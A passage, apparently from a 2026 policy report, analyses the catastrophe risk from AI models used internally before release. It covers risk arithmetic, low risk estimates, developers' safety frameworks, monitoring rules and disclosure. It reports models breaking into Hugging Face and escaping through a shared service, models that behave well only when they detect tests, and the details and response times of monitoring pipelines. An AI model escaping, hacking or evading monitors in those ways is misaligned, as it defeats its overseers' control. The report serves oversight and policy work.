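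METR acknowledges that it let companies leave the exercise without public notice at any point before they approved the release of their private information. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether another took part and withdrew. The companies that stayed knew roughly what METR had found about them, because it had sent each one a private report first.

Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were left out without notice. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this affected how readily it challenged redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report does little to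 show which of the four had the most serious problem.

METR stands by its conclusions despite this. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR then made only minor edits.

METR later obtained somewhat better terms. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in November, Anthropic could still remove anything that was not already public. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

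## Do near-zero risk estimates leave out internal use?

The prototype that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, but it did so without being released to customers. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero because developers would withhold a dangerous model has left out harm from unreleased models. How much this omission matters depends on how likely internal use is to cause a catastrophe and whether the person has other reasons for a low estimate.

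### The arithmetic

A release-based estimate multiplies three probabilities over a fixed period, such as the years to 2100:

risk = *b* × *r* × *q*

Here *b* is the chance that someone builds a model capable of causing a catastrophe, *r* is the chance that the developer releases it anyway, and *q* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe after release.

Suppose *b* is 20%, *r* is 5% and *q* is 10%. The risk is then 0.1%, or one in 1,000. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone with more faith in developers might lower *r* to 1%, which reduces the risk to 0.02%, or to zero, which makes the risk zero.

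Internal use comes before any release, so it needs its own term. Let *i* be the chance that internal use of a dangerous model causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't, which has a probability of 1 − *i*, the developer still has to decide about release:

risk = *b* × [*i* + (1 − *i*) × *r* × *q*]

With *i* at 2%, the part in brackets is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005, or 0.0249. Multiplying by 20% gives a risk of about 0.5%, five times the release-based figure.

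| Chance of catastrophe from internal use (*i*) | Total risk if *r* is 5% | Total risk if *r* is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.102% | 0.002% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 2% |

If a developer always withheld dangerous models, the release term would be zero, but *b* × *i* would not change. In the example with *i* at 2%, the risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%. Halving *i* instead would lower it to 0.3%.

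Internal use adds more risk than release once *i* is above roughly *r* × *q*, which is 0.5% here. If developers release only one dangerous model in 20, internal use adds as much risk as release when it is about a twentieth as dangerous, and if they release one in 100, when it is about a hundredth as dangerous. So the more someone trusts developers to withhold dangerous models, the more their estimate depends on the risk from internal use.

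The formula is still too simple, because it has no term for theft of the weights. Internal use can also raise *b*, because a company can use a fairly safe model to build a dangerous one sooner. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

AI experts think the risk of catastrophe depends very much on how fast AI progresses. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts it surveys regularly about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

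Suppose internal use raises the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 40%. With those medians, the overall risk would rise from 4.4% to 5.2%, even if internal use never caused a catastrophe directly. This calculation assumes that speed explains the whole difference between the forecasts, which may be wrong, since a world with rapid progress could differ in other ways.

### Why a hidden danger raises both *r* and *q*

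Multiplying *r* by *q* gives the right answer only if *q* describes the models that developers release. Someone who estimates the two numbers separately will probably picture a typical dangerous model when choosing *q*. But the dangerous models that pass a release review aren't a random sample, because the review stops those whose dangers show up in tests.

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is therefore especially likely to pass. It may also do more harm after release than a model with an obvious problem, because neither the developer nor its customers will have prepared for the harm.

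For example, suppose there are 100 dangerous models. Ninety have dangers that tests reveal, and their developers withhold all of them. The other ten have hidden dangers, and developers release five of them. As before, *r* is 5%. If releasing a model with visible dangers would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time, and releasing one with hidden dangers would do so 55% of the time, the average across all 100 models is 10%, also as before. But all five released models had hidden dangers, so the correct value of *q* is 55%. This raises the estimated risk from release from 0.1% to 0.55%.

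Hidden dangers also make internal use riskier, because a company will give more access to a model it trusts. If *i* is 1% for models with visible dangers and 11% for models with hidden ones, the average is still 2%. The total risk is then about 0.9%, with slightly more than half coming from release. Hidden dangers are therefore a problem for release-based estimates even without considering internal use.

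A company can reduce both *i* and *r* if it finds a danger before staff start using the model, but only *r* if it finds the danger in a final review.

### Estimates that lean on release decisions

LeCun is the clearest example of someone who gives a near-zero estimate and appeals to developers' restraint. In 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he considers any figure a wild guess but thinks such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

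LeCun's remark that "we won't deploy them" is only one of his reasons. He has also argued that AI systems could take over only if someone specifically designed them to, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so". A commenter quotes this argument under *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, Zvi Mowshowitz's record of LeCun's 2023 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If LeCun is right about design, models will be safe inside the company as well as outside it, and *i* will be low too.

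LeCun's low opinion of current AI lowers *b* for the near future. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said that today's methods would not produce human-level AI "for quite a while". His opinion lowers *b* less for a forecast that runs to 2100 because, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he has accepted that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence.

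LeCun has not said how much of his estimate comes from each reason, so nobody can calculate how much it would rise if he added internal use. But his figure sets an upper limit on *i*. If *b* is 20% and the total risk is below 0.01%, *i* must be below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, even if developers never release a dangerous model. If *b* is only 1%, *i* could be almost 1%. A reader can test any near-zero estimate by dividing it by *b*, the chance that someone builds a dangerous model.

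Some higher estimates also depend on what counts as deployment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying a series of premises. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar quotes the first four:

- Building advanced systems that could seek power becomes possible and affordable (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
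- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe versions that are still attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).

Together these come to about 14%. If "deployed" includes use by the developer's own staff, Carlsmith's calculation covers internal use. If it means only use by customers, the calculation leaves out internal use, as a release-based estimate does.

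### Low estimates with other grounds

Many sceptics' arguments don't depend on developers withholding dangerous models. The best record of their reasoning comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and wrote down their arguments. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

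According to Hadshar, forecasters with low estimates doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI. They also thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. These arguments apply equally to released and unreleased models.

Two of their other arguments are closer to LeCun's because they also rely on human restraint, though not on a company's decision about release. Some forecasters expected governments to regulate AI once it became risky, and some expected that people would never give AI control of anything as dangerous as nuclear weapons. These arguments may still miss some of the internal risk. An agent inside an AI company doesn't need to start with control of nuclear weapons if it can hack into other systems or help design a more dangerous successor.

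The superforecasters' doubt that such AI can be built lowered their risk estimates, but not to zero. In a follow-up survey, respondents gave a median extinction risk of 0.225%, which rose to 1% when they assumed that human-level AI would exist by 2070. If they saw almost no risk without such AI, dividing the first figure by the second suggests that they thought it had about a 22% chance of existing by then. This estimate is rough because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

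Forecasters have since become much more confident that human-level AI is coming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by spring 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed. Anyone whose risk estimate was low mainly because *b* looked small now has a reason to revisit that estimate.

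The tournament's short-term results also count against confidence in a small *b*. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that happened on four AI benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks therefore don't show that they were wrong about extinction.

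Other sceptics expect very powerful AI but see little danger from it. In spring 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking tasks. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned group.

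Those sceptics expected the world to change slowly, thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, and trusted society to respond to dangers. If they are right, the chance of existential catastrophe given such AI is only about 0.13%, by every route combined. A large *i* would be hard to reconcile with that figure, though they did not estimate *i* separately. They counted only extinction or a near-total collapse of the economy or population as a catastrophe. That would exclude a permanent dictatorship run by people with exclusive access to a powerful model, if most of the population survived.

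Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about common reasons for doubting the risk. Forty-two per cent agreed that human-level AI was too far away to worry about, 37% that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. An off switch is a reason to expect a low *i*, since it should work best on a company's own computers.

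Field's nine statements did not include the claim that companies would withhold a dangerous model. Field drew the statements from the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, so the release argument may be less common among experts than LeCun's prominence suggests. This is weak evidence because only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part and the interviews were from 2022.

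Some near-zero estimates come without a breakdown between internal use and release. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has given 0%, and the software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in a room moving into one corner. Hadshar also lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% by 2120 without its reasoning. If *b* were 20%, that estimate would require *i* to be below one in 40,000.

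### Estimates that count catastrophe from any source

Surveys of researchers usually specify the outcome but not how it might happen. In one of the largest, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it is that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

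That wording covers a catastrophe caused by a model in internal use, so adding *i* to the survey's 5% would count the same risk twice. Some respondents may have forgotten about internal use, but the survey did not ask how they reached their answers, so nobody can tell how many did.

Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and also asked for the most likely cause. Their median estimate was 10%, and 88% of their answers to the second question were loss of control over AI. Only 1% were organisational failures, the category that included accidents at AI developers and theft of their systems. Loss of control could begin inside a company or after release, so this breakdown doesn't separate the risk of internal use from the risk of release. The answers are also poor evidence about the real risk, since the models had probably learned from published human estimates.

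Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a larger exercise in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counts organisations' internal use of AI as deployment. But the experts sorted risks by type, such as cyberattacks or concentration of power, not by whether the developer had released the model. The threshold for catastrophe was also much lower than extinction, and $100 billion in damage could meet it, so these percentages are not comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

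| Estimate | Figure | Main grounds or scope | Does it leave out internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Restraint by developers, safe design, weakness of current AI | Partly; he gives no breakdown |
| Andreessen and Booch | About zero | No breakdown | Unknown |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (extinction by 2100) | Doubt about human-level AI, difficulty of killing everyone, human control | No, though some arguments may underrate it |
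| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% (existential catastrophe by 2100) | Slow change, difficulty of killing everyone, society's response | No |
| AI researchers | Median 5% | Any catastrophe caused by AI | No |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Medians of 2% and 10% by 2100 | Any AI-related catastrophe, with slow and rapid progress | No |

A near-zero risk estimate leaves out internal use only if it is low on the grounds that developers would withhold a dangerous model. Of the estimates discussed here, only LeCun's clearly relies on that reasoning, and only in part. The argument about internal use is therefore a good reply to one common reason for dismissing the risk, but it doesn't show that low estimates in general are too low, and it gives no reason to raise one that already counts every route to catastrophe.

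### Could the risk from internal use be tiny?

Someone with a release-based estimate can accept the longer formula and reply that *i* is too small to matter. If *i* were 0.01%, the total in the original example would rise only from 0.1% to 0.102%. To argue that *i* is small, they can point out that a developer can monitor its agents and shut them down, and that a model used by only one company has a smaller reach.

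Events in 2026 give this reply some support. As Axios notes, that year's *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The known harm from unreleased models also fell far short of a catastrophe.

But *i* is the risk from a model that is already capable of causing a catastrophe. The models of 2026 may have done limited damage because they couldn't do more, and if so, their record is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. A defender who cites that record to show that *i* is small has to explain why companies would also control much stronger models.

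Small risks from individual models can also add up. Suppose several companies build 20 dangerous models between them, and internal use of each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the combined risk is about 2%. The risk from release would add up in the same way, but withholding every model would prevent only the risk from release, not the risk from internal use.

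A record without catastrophes could not prove within any useful time that *i* is tiny. By a standard statistical rule, after *n* independent trials without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that *i* is below 0.05%, companies would have to use about 6,000 dangerous models without a catastrophe. Evidence about *i* therefore has to come mostly from lesser failures and deliberate tests.

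The most useful tests would measure whether a company can stop a capable agent that is trying to escape its control. Testers could instruct agents to attempt sabotage or hide copies of themselves, then record how often the company's monitors detect them and how long staff take to shut them down. A defender of a near-zero estimate would have a stronger case if monitors kept catching nearly all attempts as models improved, especially if outsiders designed the tests. If detection got worse with each generation, *i* would be harder to dismiss.

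Companies could also disclose when they discovered each serious problem. If they usually found problems before giving staff broad access, the tests that keep *r* low would also keep *i* low. If most discoveries came from staff use, as Anthropic's most worrying discoveries about Mythos Preview did, a low *r* would be much weaker evidence of a low *i*.

In the 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but that they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

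Forecasters could also estimate *i* directly. Survey designers could describe a model capable of causing a catastrophe, then ask forecasters for the chance that it does so before release and, separately, the chance that it does so afterwards. The answers would still be partly guesswork. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the overall risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". But separate answers would at least show whether people with near-zero estimates had judged internal use safe or had not considered it.

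## What rules did developers set for their own use?

The chance that internal use of a model causes a catastrophe depends partly on the rules its developer follows before deciding whether to release it. Most of the leading developers set out such rules in a published safety framework. In January 2025 METR criticised such policies for concentrating on tests just before release. By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also had rules for models that only their own staff used, but both companies still decided for themselves when many of these rules applied.

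### Four frameworks

Meta's February 2025 framework came closest to what LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had predicted a developer would do. If a model could significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. Meta would stop development only at a higher level of danger, and below that level it could keep using a model internally that was too dangerous to release.

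Google DeepMind already reviewed the safety of models with certain dangerous abilities before launching them. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and if it reaches that level in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders make the decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them.

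*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI could therefore meet the requirement with a safeguard it had barely tested.

| Developer | Trigger for internal use | Precaution | Who decides | Main change from early 2025 |
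|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than in models it has already analysed | A published analysis within 30 days | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Regular risk reports replaced a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | High ability in cybersecurity, or Critical ability in any category it tracks | Safeguards against misalignment; at the Critical level, safeguards during development | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | New monitoring and isolation rules for research and testing (from August 2026) |
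| Google DeepMind | Large-scale internal use of a model with advanced ability in AI research | A safety review | A company review body | Reviews extended to internal use (September 2025) |
| Meta | Ability to help significantly with cyber, chemical or biological attacks | Access for a core research team only; at the top level, a halt to development | Company leaders | First framework published (February 2025) |

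The frameworks have more in common than the table suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans to test models during training as well as before deployment, and commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. Both can apply to a model that is never released. But Anthropic's trigger leads to a publication, while the other three lead to a safeguard, a review or a restriction.

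### When Anthropic reports on an internal model

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly more risk than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

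If Anthropic concludes between reports that it has a riskier internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion. Staff may already have been using the model for some time before then. The rule requires Anthropic to tell the public about the model but doesn't require it to wait before using it.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in the 24-hour review of February 2026, before most of its staff could use it, but the policy doesn't require such a review or set a minimum length for one. In November 2026, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a fixed wait. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would be ten days at first and might rise to 90 as models developed problems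 that take longer to find.

A ten-day wait would give testers far more time than Anthropic's wait did, but they might still have missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, which appeared only when many people gave the model ordinary work. To catch such behaviour, a longer test would have to imitate that work, or the company would have to widen access gradually.

Under the policy, Anthropic considers chemical and biological weapons when it decides whether a new public model needs its own analysis, but for an internal model it considers only misalignment and automated research. This difference makes sense if the main worry is misuse by many anonymous customers, but less so for an employee with a helpful-only version, who could misuse the model even if it isn't misaligned.

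Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company will do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The extra check is sensible because any company in a race could use the same argument.

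### The February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) made two main claims about sabotage, meaning harmful action by a model against the company's own work. The first was that dangerous misalignment was unlikely to begin with. Anthropic based this on its experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers find it to produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model. The second was that Anthropic's tests had found some misalignment in particular contexts but no dangerous, coherent goals.

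Standard alignment tests failed to pick out the deliberately misaligned "Hacker-Opus", which weakens both claims. This makes a clean test result less reassuring, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had hidden goals.

Anthropic wrote a separate assessment for Mythos Preview that examined specific ways the model could cause harm, including copying itself out of the company and setting up a lasting rogue deployment inside it. Anthropic concluded that the model was the best aligned it had released so far but sometimes took worrying actions. An assessment like this is more useful for judging internal use than a general verdict on the model's character, because readers can check each route to harm against the safeguards meant to block it.

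METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6 and came to quite different views of them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on sabotage clearly, though METR, which had seen the unredacted report, wanted more analysis in places.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Anthropic had reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to settle whether it could do the job. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

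METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. A lack of such reports is evidence only if the public can use the model. For an unreleased model, reviewers would have to rely on their own tests and on whatever the company showed them, so a weak argument in the company's report would matter more.

METR recommended a larger survey with more precise answer options, along with other evidence that might give earlier warning. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public text after its review. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a risk report without having any power over the model.

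### The August report and Model 2

Anthropic's second report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the unreleased "Model 2" was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change shows that the company will report bad news about itself. But the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't attach a probability to either word, so readers can't work out the chance of catastrophe from internal use from the ratings. The same change of wording could describe an increase from one in a million to one in 10,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

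Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. METR later agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the end of the period the report covered. One way to cross it is for AI to make progress twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect now without AI's help. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI brought it back up to the old pace, AI would be doubling the speed of research, but the company would not have crossed the threshold this way.

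Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that steady progress might continue at the same rate. That aim is reasonable, but a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, which would give a misaligned model many chances to interfere. According to METR's October figures, Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI. If METR's baseline is close to Anthropic's, the first figure is just below the threshold and the second is clearly below it.

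The report also disclosed a serious lapse. Anthropic introduced classifiers in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million unfiltered conversations averaged roughly 400,000 a day.

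Anthropic's policy since 2024 had allowed weaker protection for trusted users than for the public, but this gap was an oversight. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed it earlier and later judged that the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had thought. The case supports Stix and colleagues' expectation that safeguards would be weaker inside a company than outside it. Contractors are less likely than customers to talk publicly about a missing filter, and less likely than the outside researchers who test public products to look for one.

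### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

Before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and its staff's use of coding agents, which it thought carried the highest risk. Its monitors were not running on the hacking test that caused the break-in.

OpenAI then had a second reason to tighten its rules, because its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and from that date it required monitoring whenever an Astra model used tools, including in ordinary research. The rule for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol covered only reinforcement learning and tests.

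According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors monitor the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards.

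OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous agent could keep running for about an hour. In the incident OpenAI disclosed in September, staff took much longer than an hour to stop the run, even though a person had begun reviewing the alert within minutes. That doesn't necessarily mean staff broke the rule, which applies only to the most severe alerts.

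OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A company that accepts this much extra computing is probably taking the problem seriously, but it also has a reason to cut back later, especially if the monitors find little.

OpenAI also changed the computers on which it trains and tests models, and now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It designed the network so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. This was a direct response to agents using a shared service as a route out in July. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to models built for cybersecurity. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they could meet these rules, and OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety research.

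OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", detailed arguments that industries such as aviation use to show a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing a framework for it.

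After an outside test in October found gaps in its internal monitoring, OpenAI widened the coverage. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the statement that EconoTimes summarised, sets different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The 2025 framework had required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, but many of the new rules for training and testing also apply to less dangerous models.

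OpenAI announced most of these rules in blog posts. In August it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company saw the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards. Outsiders can check a company against one document more easily than against a series of announcements, and a formal framework usually makes clearer who can grant an exception. A rule in a blog post can still work just as well while the company follows it.

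The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a company should disclose

In their 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of what developers should disclose about internal models, because existing rules rarely specify this. The list has four headings:

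- Capabilities: how an internal model is related to public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's computing for running models it uses.
- Usage: which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: which safeguards cover the model, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the model performs on tests of misalignment.
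- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it does when it sees worrying behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers could help competitors or attackers. They suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. For example, a company could tell the public that it monitors its agents but share the monitor's exact design only with a reviewer. They also worry that disclosing a big shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own research.

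Four of the disclosures have priority because they would be especially useful and relatively easy to make. OpenAI's August statement about its new rules covers some of them much better than others.

| Priority disclosure | What OpenAI published on 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Behaviours it monitors and its planned response | A list of behaviours, with a 30-minute limit for responding to the most severe alerts |
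| How internal models' abilities differ from those of public models | A warning that Astra may have critical hacking ability, but no scores |
| Safeguards on internal models | A detailed account of monitoring, isolation and alignment training |
| Share of training changes that a human expert reviews | No figure |

OpenAI didn't write the statement to answer this list, so the gaps are not broken promises. The statement has a lot about safeguards but little about how the company uses its models. For example, it doesn't give the number of staff with access to Astra or how long the company's agents work alone. OpenAI's September report on research acceleration filled some of these gaps with figures on agent hours and human intervention.

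The missing figure on human review is probably the most important one for judging the danger that a model will pass its faults on to its successor. A misaligned model has to fool people repeatedly if they check nearly every change it makes to its successor's training, but it can mostly avoid them if they check one change in a hundred.

System cards could include more of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has less than a page on internal deployment and more than 25 pages on how well the company can monitor the model. But companies publish system cards only when they release a model, so an internal-only model may never get one. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer regular reports, at least every 90 days and sooner if internal use changes significantly. A company whose risks had barely changed could mostly confirm its previous report.

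They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, because a company could understate what its models do and people without access to its systems might not know. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false statement would leave a written record. That argument is stronger if false statements are likely to be discovered, which also depends on access.

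### How much are voluntary rules worth?

Voluntary rules have changed what companies do. Anthropic credits its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's Critical level led it to restrict work on Astra before the model was public, at considerable cost. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be useful until he read the August one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praises it for revealing alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, assuming the company has not left out the worst without saying so.

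A company that writes its own rules can weaken them. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

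Anthropic kept a conditional version of the old commitment. It would delay development of a model able to automate its research if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or if every competitor with such a model had strong protections that Anthropic did not yet match. It would also consider pausing in other cases. The two conditions are hard to meet in a close race between several secretive companies, which is when a firm commitment would restrain Anthropic most.

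Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's reasoning about competition may still be right, but if so, people should expect other companies to drop their commitments when keeping them becomes a competitive disadvantage, and should give less weight to any promise a company can cancel on its own.

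The rules Anthropic recommends for the industry are stricter than those it has adopted. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies have internal controls strong enough to stop even their chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plans for that stage include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. These searches could catch a great deal of such behaviour, but a chief executive who controls the company may also control who reads the results.

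A company also decides who gets to check its work. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. That rule would not have required METR's reviews of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing them, but the policy also left it free to refuse.

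Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while most staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change may well prevent leaks, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

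Governments had not fully replaced this self-regulation. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during development. It offered to help companies develop better practices but was not seeking to impose requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

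Embedded assessors could make company rules easier to trust. They would have roughly the same access as an employee to internal systems, staff and documents, whereas most outside testers have worked through the interfaces that customers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research centre GovAI in September 2026, reports that the heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such assessments. It recommends that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. They would examine how a company monitors its agents, what permissions it gives them and how well aligned its models are. An assessor with that access could have asked why a filter was not running on contractors' conversations, or why nobody was monitoring a hacking test. Companies would still have to agree to let assessors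 publish the answers.

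## What did the law require for internal use?

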